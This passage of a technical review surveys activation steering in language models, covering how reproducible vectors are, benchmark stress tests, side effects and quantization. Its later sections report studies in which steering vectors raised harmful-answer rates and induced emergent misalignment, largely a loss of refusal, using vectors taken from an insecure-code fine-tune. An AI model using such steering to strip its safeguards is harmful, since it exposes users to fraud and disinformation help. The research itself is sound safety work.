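The cosine similarity between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so even 0.07 is slightly more than chance. Some of the difference probably arises because, at the moment of recording, the model has just read an answer if the letter is filled in but is about to choose one if it isn't.

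Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also compared where vectors built from different prompt types succeeded. For many pairs of prompt types, the correlation of effects across datasets was above 0.8, so a behaviour that was easy to steer with one type was usually easy to steer with the other. Across individual inputs, the correlations were much more mixed, and many were negative for vectors built from worked examples alone. A company that replaced one of these vectors with another could therefore get the same benchmark score while different customers received the badly steered answers.

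The thesis acknowledges that the comparison may have favoured vectors built in the test format from the original CAA work, because all vectors were tested in that format.

### How many examples a stable vector needs

Braun also measured how much a vector changes when the prompt type stays the same and only the examples differ. For each of the 36 datasets, he built a reference vector from 500 contrast pairs. He then drew 25 random subsets at each of several sizes, from 15 to 150 pairs, built a vector from each and compared its direction with the reference. For most datasets, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

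These figures are somewhat flattering as a test of rebuilding, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Two teams that each wrote their own 150 pairs would have no examples in common. If the differences within pairs scatter independently around their average, the similarity between two such vectors is roughly

similarity ≈ 1 / (1 + (r² − 1)/n)

where n is the number of pairs per vector and r is the length of a typical pair's difference divided by the length of the finished vector. Averaging shortens the vector when the differences point in different directions, so a large r means that the pairs disagree. In Braun's data, r was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable ones. The table applies the formula to these two values, so its entries are estimates and not measurements.

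| Pairs per vector | Similarity if r = 2 | Similarity if r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 150 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

For r = 4 and 150 pairs, the same assumptions give a similarity of 0.97 with a 500-pair reference that includes those 150 pairs, which agrees with Braun's measurements. Two independent teams should expect a similarity of only about 0.91 between their vectors, and that figure assumes they draw their examples from the same kind of source.

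Agreement between the pairs also predicted how well a vector would work. Braun took the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the finished vector, and averaged it over the dataset. Datasets with a higher average had larger steering effects and fewer wrong-way inputs. So did datasets in which the two groups of recorded states, with and without the behaviour, were well separated along the vector. He measured this separation as

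d′ = (distance between the group averages) / (standard deviation within the groups)

If the averages are 2 units apart and the standard deviation is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily, so one fixed shift can't suit most inputs.

These relationships hold between behaviours, but they don't show which prompt type to use. Vectors built from instructions, without a filled-in letter, reached 0.95 similarity to their reference on most datasets after only 10 pairs, far sooner than the standard CAA vectors, but steered no better. They probably converged quickly because every pair contained the same added instruction, so the differences within pairs mostly reflected that text. A builder who gets nearly the same vector twice has used enough examples, but the vector may still not work on most inputs.

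### Which activations go into the vector

Braun's seven prompt types all take their activations from one token at the end of the text. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared a wider range of sources. They varied the text the model read and the tokens that supplied the activations, but kept the rule for adding the vector the same. Their 20 targets included mentioning coffee, sounding angry, refusing every request and giving nonsensical answers. A judge model counted an answer as a success if it showed the target and was readable. The table gives the average success rate across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and several ways of computing the vector.

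| Text the model read | Last token only | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Vectors taken from the answer alone were the weakest, even though the answer already contains the behaviour. The best ones came from the last token before the answer, when the model has read the instruction and is about to follow it. Ye and colleagues tested this explanation on tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, where the work is finished once the answer appears. Activations from just before the answer again steered far better than those from a text that included it. Removing the before-the-answer direction from vectors averaged over the instruction, question and answer cut success by 8 to 22 percentage points.

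Tail subtraction is an improved way to build steering vectors. The builder runs the model on an instruction, some examples, a new question and the opening words of an answer, then on the question and opening words alone, and subtracts the model's second internal state from the first. Both texts end in the same words, so the effect of those words largely cancels out. For vectors made by averaging, using tail subtraction instead of ordinary negative examples raised success from 60% to 86% on Gemma-2-9B, from 58% to 73% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 35% to 55% on Llama-3.1-8B.

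These rates are the best Ye and colleagues found across many layers and strengths, so an operator who fixes one setting in advance should expect lower ones. When they chose the settings on separate questions, vectors built from the last token before the answer still beat vectors averaged over the answer by 20 to 29 points, depending on the model. Each vector came from only 16 prompts per target, and the success rates don't show how much a vector built from 16 other prompts would differ.

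This differs from Braun and colleagues' finding that the prompt type hardly matters, perhaps because the two tests measure different things. Braun and colleagues measured a shift between two answer options, at one layer and one strength, and even a weak vector can produce some shift on that measure. Ye and colleagues required the target to appear in a readable free-text answer. Their weakest sources also average over a whole answer, which none of Braun and colleagues' seven prompt types does. Still, filling in the answer letter made little difference in Braun and colleagues' study, while adding the answer before reading the last token roughly halved success in Ye and colleagues' study. Nobody has yet scored the same vectors both ways.

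### Difference of means, principal components and classifiers

A builder must also choose how to combine the recorded activations into one vector. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compared the difference of means with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, and the weights of a classifier trained to tell the two groups apart.

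Their theoretical argument is short. Let D be the difference within a randomly chosen pair. A vector v that turned every state without the behaviour into its partner would equal D each time. The average squared error splits into two parts:

average of |D − v|² = average of |D − mean(D)|² + |mean(D) − v|²

The choice of v affects only the last term, which is zero when v is the difference of means. No fixed vector can reduce the other term, the scatter between pairs. This explains why even the best fixed vector can fail on many inputs. However, the theorem is about distances between activations and does not directly describe the model's answers.

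PCA can miss the direction that pairs share. Suppose two pairs have the differences (2, 3) and (2, −3). Their mean is (2, 0), the part they share. PCA first subtracts that mean, and all the remaining variation lies along (0, 1), which is perpendicular to it.

In tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13, the difference of means ranked first on all seven behaviours. The table shows the average probability (%) of the target answer for four of these behaviours.

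| Behaviour | Difference of means | PCA of differences | PCA of all states | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 85.7 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 79.5 |
| Refusal | 87.5 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 79.2 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 40.3 |
| Wealth seeking | 63.8 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 55.8 |

In Ye and colleagues' main comparison, by contrast, PCA of differences was the strongest method. The choice of steering strengths may explain much of the disagreement. Im and Li scaled their PCA vectors to length 1 and tried multipliers only up to 3, while the difference of means kept its original length. Their two PCA methods scored within half a point of each other on all seven behaviours, as expected if neither vector was long enough to change the model much. Ye and colleagues chose the range of strengths separately for each method and model. The vectors' direction also matters, since Im and Li's plots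 show PCA vectors nearly perpendicular to the difference between the groups. Im and Li's result is good evidence for using the difference of means by default, but the size of its lead is doubtful.

A difference-of-means vector is easier to rebuild because it needs no training and has a definite sign and length. A principal component has no definite sign or length, so two correct PCA programs can return opposite vectors from the same data. A classifier's weights depend on the learning rate and the number of training steps.

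### Fifty behaviours and the inverted U

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 targets, including double spacing, pirate speech, personality traits, deception and imitating Marie Curie. They built each vector at layer 15 from five encouraging and five discouraging prompts, each paired with 20 questions, and tried strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100.

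As the strength increased, the trait score rose to a peak at a low to moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped throughout. A slope can't describe such a curve. If the scores at strengths 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were 20, 60, 80, 60 and 20, the fitted slope would be zero, although steering works very well at 4. Steerability is therefore useful only where the response is roughly straight. Tan and colleagues found similar trends across several ranges of multipliers, but all the ranges were fairly small, and the team measured logits, not the quality of free text.

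The type of target made a large difference. For personality traits, steered answers averaged 90.8, slightly above the 87.9 for prompting the same model. For public figures, they averaged only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can amplify a tendency but can't supply facts about a person's life. Overall, steering cut relevance to 44.0, compared with around 80 for prompting, so many of the high trait scores came from answers that strayed from the question.

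They also varied the number of examples used to build each vector. For a vegan persona, vectors from small sets worked best at low strengths, while vectors from larger sets could be used at higher strengths. Random error may explain part of this, because it lengthens a vector as well as changing its direction. With r = 4, a vector from 10 pairs would be nearly 60% longer than one from a very large set. Someone who rebuilds a vector from a different number of examples should therefore choose the strength again.

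### Why the predictors disagree

Bas and Novak tested whether steering works better when the positive and negative examples are more widely separated. Across the 50 behaviours, they found almost no correlation (−0.045). Braun found a clear relationship between separation and steering success across 36 behaviours. The two studies used different measures, which could explain why their results differ.

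| | Braun's thesis | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Distance between groups divided by the spread within them | Average difference, not divided by the spread |
| Success | Change in the logit difference caused by steering | Trait score of the steered answers |
| Test | Two answer options | Free text rated by a judge model |
| Strength | Small and fixed, or a narrow range | 1 to 20 |

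A raw difference can be misleading because a gap of 4 units with a spread of 4 separates two groups less well than a gap of 2 with a spread of 0.5. The choice of success score also matters, because a model that is already agreeable will score high on agreeableness whether or not the vector does anything. Braun's measure corrects for this by subtracting the unsteered result. At high strengths, incoherent answers could also hide any relationship.

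The missing division by the spread is probably not the whole explanation, because in Braun's data the more steerable behaviours also tended to have larger raw differences. Bas and Novak also describe their measure inconsistently, in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between the trait scores of the example texts. If it was the latter, the two studies tested different predictors. Braun's measures are better supported, but only for multiple-choice questions on one model.

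Tan and colleagues used one method of building vectors across different behaviours and models, and concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Ye and colleagues varied the method while keeping the behaviours fixed, and found that the source of the activations matters a great deal. These findings are compatible because the two studies varied different things.

### What a builder has to publish

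The record of a steered run contains the finished vector but not how it was made. Rebuilding the vector also takes the following information.

| Item to publish | Why a rebuild needs it |
|---|---|
| All contrast pairs with their full prompts, including the order of the answer options | Different prompt types gave vectors with similarities as low as 0.07 |
| The tokens that supplied the activations, and any averaging over them | This choice alone can more than halve the success rate |
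| The text that served as the negative example | Ordinary negatives and tail subtraction give different vectors |
| The method of computing the vector, with its scaling, sign and any training settings | PCA and classifiers leave these open |
| The checkpoint, layer and number format during recording | A quantized copy of the model, for example, produces slightly different activations |
| The candidate strengths, and the questions and score used to choose between them | The same α can be too strong for a vector built from fewer pairs |
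| The effect on every test input, with the standard deviation and the wrong-way share | The average doesn't reveal failures |

A builder with 300 contrast pairs could also measure reproducibility directly by building two vectors from separate sets of 150 and running both on the same test inputs. The cosine similarity between the vectors would show whether the direction is stable, and the correlation between their effects would show whether the same inputs fail each time. Braun's subsampling covers only the direction. The correlation between effects matters more to an operator who has to replace a thoroughly tested vector, because it shows how many of the old test results still apply.

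## Stress tests with the steering settings frozen

A stress test measures how a steering vector's effect changes when the input changes but the vector, layer and strength stay fixed. Live requests soon differ from the test questions an operator used to choose the layer and strength, because users write in other languages and product teams edit the system prompt. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) lists prompt templates among the factors that affect how well steering works, and notes that the effect can weaken when inputs differ from the data used to build the vector.

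Many experiments instead choose the strength again for each condition, which is an easier test to pass. Suppose a vector makes a model answer 80% of requests cautiously at strength α = 1. Under a reworded system prompt, the rate falls to 55% at α = 1 but is 80% at α = 2. A team that retunes would report 80% for both prompts, but a server that always applies α = 1 would drop to 55% under the reworded one. Operators can't easily retune for live requests, because they would have to recognise each new condition and have scored examples of it.

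### One strength and three gates

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, built a benchmark that tests steering without retuning the settings. It uses multiple-choice questions to cover eight behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and survival instinct. The main measure, called the control score here, is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. They compared CAA, two versions of PCA, and Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which takes its vector from a linear classifier.

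They choose the strength as follows:

1. Set aside calibration questions from several datasets and keep them out of all later tests.
2. Compute the control score on each dataset at every candidate strength.
3. Summarise each strength's scores by a fixed quantile, such as the median.
4. Pick the strength with the highest summary. If several are nearly equal, prefer one whose neighbours also score well.

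The formula does not specify which quantile to use, and the choice can change which steering strength ranks higher. If one strength scores 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74 on three datasets and another scores 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90, the second ranks higher by the median, but the first ranks higher by a low quantile.

The team selected a strength of 1 for CAA on all four models. For ITI and both PCA methods, they used 20 on three models and 2 on Gemma-7B. They list one strength per method and model for all eight behaviours, whereas most operators would tune each vector separately. The selection rule also doesn't account for general ability, so a method can fail because it damages the model at strength 20, even if a lower strength would have been acceptable.

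Each method then has to pass three gates at the chosen strength.

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Control, on unchanged questions | Score of at least 0.70, at least 0.15 above the unsteered model; accuracy up by at least 5 points; variance of at most 0.02 |
| General ability | Average accuracy on four standard benchmarks falls by no more than 2 points |
| Robustness | At least 80% of the control score retained under every changed condition |

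Ding and colleagues define the variance in two ways. Their formula uses right and wrong answers, but their summary of the metrics uses the change in probability on each input. Only the second definition fits their results, in which unsteered models have a variance of 0 despite getting many questions wrong. Under that definition, the limit of 0.02 allows a standard deviation of 0.14 between inputs, so the first gate also limits how much the change in probability varies between ordinary inputs.

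The robustness gate uses six changed conditions:

- *Role text* tells the model that it is taking part in an evaluation.
- *Standpoint text* gives it a rule to follow that may conflict with the steering.
- *A new template* labels the options 1 and 2 instead of A and B.
- *Translation* puts the question into Chinese.
- *Base64* encodes the question as a string of letters, digits and symbols, with a message explaining the format.
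- *Few examples* means rebuilding the vector from a small part of the original data, such as 10%, and averaging over three random draws.

The few-examples condition changes the vector and leaves the input alone, so it tests rebuild reproducibility.

### Results for refusal

Ding and colleagues report all six conditions only for refusal, using CAA and ITI on four models. In the table, the change in general ability is in percentage points. The last two columns show the lowest share of the control score retained.

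| Model and method | Unsteered score | Steered score | General ability | Lowest retention | Lowest without Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, CAA | 0.65 | 0.77 | +1.50 | 66% | 82% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ITI | 0.65 | 0.77 | −11.25 | 66% | 77% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, CAA | 0.67 | 0.75 | −0.50 | 64% | 89% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, ITI | 0.67 | 0.75 | −6.00 | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CAA | 0.62 | 0.66 | −1.75 | 76% | 83% |
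| Qwen2.5-7B, ITI | 0.62 | 0.65 | −7.25 | 75% | 91% |
| Gemma-7B, CAA | 0.42 | 0.58 | +0.25 | 83% | 83% |
| Gemma-7B, ITI | 0.42 | 0.64 | −5.25 | 72% | 86% |

All eight combinations of method and model fail the control gate, so none passes all three gates. CAA passes the general-ability gate on all four models, while ITI fails it on all four. Only CAA on Gemma-7B passes the robustness gate.

Whether a model passes the first gate depends heavily on its starting score. Llama-2-7B-Chat starts at 0.65 and would have to reach 0.80 to gain the required 0.15, and a model that started above 0.85 could never gain that much. CAA on Gemma-7B gains 0.16 and meets the accuracy and variance requirements, but fails because its final score of 0.58 is too low. Steering raised the score in all eight cases, but the vectors that failed were too weak or uneven to meet the thresholds.

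The test set also seems to be small. Every single-vector accuracy on refusal is a multiple of 0.02, which suggests 50 questions. The 5-point accuracy requirement then amounts to three questions.

The general-ability results separate the methods more clearly, since ITI's losses are well beyond the 2-point limit. However, a method can pass on average while losing more than 2 points on one benchmark. CAA passes on Qwen2.5-7B, for example, although accuracy on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, falls from 78% to 74%.

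### What the retention ratio measures

The benchmark calculates retention by dividing the steered score under the changed condition by the steered score on unchanged questions. This ratio counts the model's unsteered performance as part of the steering effect. For CAA on hallucination in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the reported score is 0.59 unsteered, 0.78 steered, and 0.67 steered with role text. Retention is 0.67/0.78 = 86%, which passes comfortably. But steering originally added 0.78 − 0.59 = 0.19. If role text leaves the unsteered score at 0.59, steering now adds 0.67 − 0.59 = 0.08, or 42% of the original gain.

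The figures in this example may contain an error. The published hallucination results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on unchanged questions match the corrigibility results exactly, both for the unsteered model and for all four methods. The hallucination results seem to be the wrong ones, because one PCA method scores 0.36 there but between 0.60 and 0.70 in four changed conditions. The arithmetic still illustrates the flaw in the ratio, but the 42% is not a reliable measurement.

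The refusal results show the same flaw without this problem. Here are the control scores for CAA:

| Condition | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, unchanged questions | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Steered, unchanged questions | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Steered, few examples | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Steered, role text | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
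| Steered, standpoint text | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Steered, new template | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Steered, Chinese | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Steered, Base64 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the steered score falls below the ordinary unsteered score of 0.62 under all five changes to the prompt. The result still counts as robust under four of them, with retention of 83% to 92%. If a vector stopped working and the score returned to its unsteered level, retention would be 0.62/0.66 = 94%. The same calculation gives more than 80% for six of the eight combinations of model and method, so in those cases a vector could lose its whole effect and still count as robust.

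The published stress results don't include unsteered scores under the changed conditions, so readers can't calculate how much of the steering effect survived. This omission matters most for Base64, where the steered scores lie between 0.46 and 0.51 across refusal and hallucination, both methods and all four models. That is about what a model would get by guessing between two options. A vector can push a model towards refusing, but if the model can't decode the text, it can't tell whether A or B is the refusal, and the vector can't direct it to the right one.

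Ding and colleagues interpret the collapse as brittle steering, on the grounds that encoding preserves the meaning. Their diagnostics are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the model could not read Base64. In a case they examined closely, ITI on Llama-2-13B-Chat, steering moved the hidden state slightly further with Base64 than with plain text, and in a more consistent direction across questions, so the vector was still acting on the model. Running the encoded prompts without steering, or asking a few easy factual questions in Base64, would test this explanation.

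Most of the robustness results also depend on Base64. Without it, all the combinations except ITI on Llama-2-7B-Chat would pass, seven of the eight. CAA on Gemma-7B passes even with Base64 because its steered score was only 0.58, and it keeps 83% of that when it falls to 0.48. A vector must score at least 0.70 to pass the first gate, so a drop to 0.50 would leave it with at most 71% of its steered score. No method could therefore pass both gates on a model that can only guess at Base64.

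The benchmark is therefore too harsh on models that can't read Base64 and too lenient on vectors that lose their effect under milder changes. A better measure would subtract the unsteered score in each condition:

gain under stress = steered score under stress − unsteered score under stress

Teams should report this gain next to the gain on unchanged questions, and be careful about dividing one by the other to get the percentage retained. Llama-2-13B-Chat gained only 0.08 on the unchanged questions, so an error of 0.02 in the stressed gain would change that percentage by 25 points.

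The multiple-choice results may not carry over to assistants that write free text. The benchmark asks only single questions, so it can't measure a decline over a long conversation. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may read Base64 well enough to make it a fair test.

### Steering under reworded instructions

*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* provides more favourable evidence. It studies a reasoning error in which a model calls an argument valid because its conclusion sounds plausible. The team used 2,400 training arguments to build vectors, subtracting the average activations behind wrong judgements from those behind right ones. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, steering raised accuracy from 58.2% to 73.6% and reduced the content effect from 44.0 to 6.4 points. The content effect is an average of two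 accuracy gaps, one between plausible and implausible arguments and the other between valid and invalid ones.

The earlier finding that these vectors still work under paraphrased instructions also held for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with paraphrases written by GPT-4.5. Rewording instructions is closer to what a product team might do than encoding a question in Base64. But the researchers kept only the vector fixed and tried strengths from −3 to 3 under the new wording, so the settings were not frozen.

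When the team made a larger change to the prompt by adding four worked examples, the best strength changed sign, from −1.5 to 0.9 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 1.8 to −0.3 for Gemma 2 2B. If the vector stayed the same, a fixed strength could then push the model the wrong way. If the team rebuilt the vectors for the longer prompt, the new vectors may also point in a different direction, which would explain part of the reversal.

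Some changes to the prompt also raised scores in FaithSteer-BENCH. Role text increased the steered refusal score in five of the eight combinations, with the largest increase on Llama-2-13B-Chat, where the ITI score rose from 0.75 to 0.88. The role text alone might make the model refuse more often, so the higher score may not show that the steering still works. A result for survival instinct on the same model makes this more plausible. CAA raised the score only from 0.30 to 0.40 on unchanged questions, but the steered score reached 0.58 when standpoint text was added. The added text probably caused most of that increase, though only an unsteered run with the same text could confirm it.

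### Side effects outside the target behaviour

A vector can keep its intended effect and still change untested behavior. On ProntoQA, another reasoning test, the vectors meant to reduce content effects raised the small Llama model's accuracy from 49.6% to 53.6% but lowered Gemma 2 9B's from 62.2% to 52.2%.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured the side effects of steering across 67 behaviours on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour and kept the roughly 50 per model that reliably produced the intended effect. They tested each of these vectors at five strengths on 96 prompts covering six kinds of request, such as coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful questions. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

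Between 33% and 50% of the pairings of a steered behaviour with a measured one showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. These changes were measured across the widest range of steering strengths that still gave usable text, so an operator using a modest strength should expect smaller ones.

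Side effects can be asymmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The effects were fairly reproducible across prompts, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86 when Ong and colleagues calculated them all from two separate sets of prompts. The researchers also correctly predicted the direction of a major side effect from unsteered text alone in 68% to 78% of cases. These predictions are useful for deciding what to test first, but they would still miss or misjudge many effects.

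Steering can make a model less safe even when the vector is unrelated to refusal. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered three models towards or away from corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, and measured how often adversarial prompts got harmful answers. On average, that rate rose from 24.5% to 35.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 9.0% to 26.8% on Qwen2.5-14B, and from 1.5% to 12.5% on Llama-3.1-8B.

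Li and Kasneci then used optimisation to find a direction responsible for most of the loss of safety, and removed it from the vectors. This lowered the rates to 15.7%, 7.5% and 2.3% and largely preserved the intended effect. Each corrected vector is a new steering setting, however, so it needs its own tests.

Researchers disagree about whether a steering vector's similarity to the model's refusal direction predicts the loss of safety. Li and Kasneci cite earlier work in which it did, but Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that similarity and the effect on refusal. They measured ordinary and borderline requests rather than adversarial ones, which might explain the difference. Even so, an operator shouldn't treat low similarity as proof of safety.

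### Misalignment induced by steering

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that a steering vector can transfer a similar effect to a model whose weights are unchanged.

The researchers fine-tuned a copy of each model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then ran the original and the copy on the same coding requests, without the answers, and averaged the difference in activations to get one vector for each layer. They added these vectors to the original model at two to four layers with a strength of 3, during the prompt and the next three generation steps.

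The tests used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and 300 from HEx-PHI, which cover subjects such as fraud and disinformation. A judge model counted an answer as misaligned if it was harmful and coherent. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers on StrongREJECT, and the last column gives the steered result on HEx-PHI.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered | Steered, HEx-PHI |
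|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 15.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.4 | 34.0 |

Steering produced more misaligned answers than fine-tuning did on every model. In a control experiment on Qwen3.5-27B, vectors from a copy fine-tuned on secure code, applied at the same strength and to the same layers, produced no misaligned answers on either benchmark, and nearly all the answers were coherent. Adding a vector therefore doesn't cause the misalignment alone, and the vector's source matters.

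These benchmarks measure only part of what "misalignment" covers. All the requests are openly harmful, so the results mainly show a loss of refusal. Earlier research on emergent misalignment also used open-ended questions, where a model can express harmful views even if it still refuses direct requests. The vectors are also unusual because they come from a model trained on bad data instead of from ordinary contrast pairs. The finding matters most for operators who use someone else's vectors. Cao and colleagues mention that vectors could be stored in a database and retrieved for each request. An operator who tested such a vector only on coding would not see its effect on questions about fraud.

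A safety test at the wrong strength could miss the problem as well. In a separate experiment on Qwen3.5-27B, Cao and colleagues steered layers 0 to 15 at five strengths:

| Strength | Misaligned answers | Average coherence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 94 |
| 2.5 | 37.4% | not listed |
| 3 | 12.8% | 26 |
| 5 | 0.0% | 4 |

The rate was also 8.6% at strength 2. It fell at strengths above 2.5 because the text became incoherent, and only 4 of 313 answers were coherent at strength 5. A safety check therefore has to use the exact strength the operator plans to deploy, and report coherence alongside harm.

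The measured rate varied even with the settings fixed. In their main results for Qwen3.5-27B, Cao and colleagues report 23.3% misaligned answers on StrongREJECT at strength 3 in layers 22 to 25. In their comparison of layers, they report 33.6% for the same model, benchmark, strength and layers. With 313 questions, that is 105 misaligned answers instead of 73, a larger gap than random sampling would usually produce. The paper doesn't explain it. A team with only one of these runs as its baseline could mistake a ten-point difference for the effect of a software update.

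## Changing precision, software or model version: controlled comparisons

A steering vector's effect can change, even when the vector and every prompt stay the same, if an operator compresses the model to fit a cheaper GPU, upgrades the serving engine or moves to a newer checkpoint. The evidence is strongest for compression, and in the published tests steering vectors mostly still work after it. There is almost no evidence about routine updates to the software or the model.

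### Strength relative to the size of the hidden state

The same steering strength can be a large push in one model and a tiny one in another. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) measured the average length of the hidden state at the steered layer in four models. They scaled all their vectors to length 1, so the steering strength α equals the length of the push. The last two columns show the range of strengths at which few answers failed in their tests of steering answer length.

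| Model | Length of hidden state | Push at α = 4 | Safe range of α | Safe range, relative to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 43% | −6 to 8 | −64% to 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | 38% | −4 to 4 | −38% to 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267.1 | 1.5% | −40 to 40 | −15% to 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403.3 | 1.0% | −200 to 200 | −50% to 50% |

The highest usable strength is 4 for Mistral and 200 for Gemma. Dividing strength by the length of the state reduces this fifty-fold difference to less than sixfold, so it gives a better starting point for a new model but doesn't replace testing. Part of the remaining difference may come from massive activations, a few coordinates that are far larger than the rest. They can account for most of a state's length but are a poor guide to how strongly the other coordinates respond.

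A record of the operating point should include the average length of the hidden state at the steered layer. Without it, a reader can't tell whether α = 4 adds a small change or one nearly half as long as the hidden state.

### What quantization changes

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, about 8 GB at 8 bits and about 4 GB at 4 bits. Eight bits can represent 256 values and four bits only 16, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest available value and keeps a scale factor for each group of weights. NF4, a common 4-bit format, places more of its 16 values near zero to suit weights that follow a bell curve.

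Bhandari and Wade tested weight-only quantization, which leaves the activations at 16 bits, so the software can add a steering vector exactly as before. But the rounded weights produce slightly different activations, which changes any vector built from them. The later layers may also respond differently to the same added vector.

They built a CAA vector separately on the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of each model, using the same contrast pairs, to measure how much the direction changed. They repeated this with five draws of pairs. The 8-bit vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.989 to 0.998 with the 16-bit ones, and the 4-bit vectors 0.945 to 0.990. The lowest 4-bit values were for Llama-3.1-8B, where 0.945 corresponds to an angle of 19 degrees. The earlier estimate puts the expected similarity at about 0.91 when two teams each write 150 contrast pairs for a hard-to-steer behaviour. Compressing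 a model may therefore change a vector's direction less than rewriting the contrast pairs does.

### Comparing costs at a matched effect

Similar directions don't guarantee similar side effects. Bhandari and Wade also asked whether steering a quantized model costs more general ability, and they compared the models at the same effect instead of the same strength. The procedure, for one behaviour, is:

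1. Steer the 16-bit model at a range of strengths and find the largest effect.
2. Set a target of half that effect, or 40% or 30% if reaching half costs too much accuracy.
3. Find the strength at which each version of the model reaches the target.
4. Subtract each version's accuracy at that strength from its own unsteered accuracy. This is the cost of steering.
5. Subtract the 16-bit model's cost from the quantized model's cost.

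Suppose steering lowers the 16-bit model's score from 0.90 to 0.86 and the 8-bit model's from 0.89 to 0.86. The drops are 0.04 and 0.03, so steering lowers the 8-bit model's score by 0.01 less.

The steered behaviour was positive or negative sentiment, scored by a classifier. Accuracy was measured on 200 GSM8K arithmetic problems. The unsteered scores in the table come from the companion experiment on answer length, which included a fourth model.

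| Model | Unsteered accuracy at 16, 8 and 4 bits | Extra cost, 8-bit | Extra cost, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.911, 0.906, 0.877 | −0.011 | +0.014 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863, 0.874, 0.842 | +0.012 | +0.012 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.545, 0.480, 0.365 | −0.024 | −0.080 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.817, 0.824, 0.767 | not tested | not tested |
| Three models pooled | | −0.010 | −0.017 |

The 90% interval for the pooled 8-bit result runs from −0.026 to 0.007, inside the margin of 0.03 that Bhandari and Wade set in advance. The 4-bit interval, −0.067 to 0.033, is too wide to show whether the result is within that margin. They call even the 8-bit result descriptive because they have so far pooled only three of the twelve planned combinations of model and behaviour.

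For Mistral, quantization did far more damage than steering. The 4-bit version lost 18 points before anyone added a vector, compared with a steering cost of 2 to 5 points for the 16-bit models. This also explains why steering 4-bit Mistral looks cheap, since a model that has already lost so much accuracy has less left to lose. (The paper puts the variation in the other three models at under four points, but its own figures for Gemma differ by almost six.)

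Side effects should be compared at a matched steering effect, but that comparison doesn't show what happens when an operator keeps the strength α fixed. The strength needed to reach the target on a quantized model ranged from 0.74 to 1.12 times the 16-bit strength, with no consistent direction. Bhandari and Wade regard this as stable, but at the low end, a strength carried over from the 16-bit model would be 35% higher than the quantized model needs. Some of the spread is probably error in locating the target on a noisy curve.

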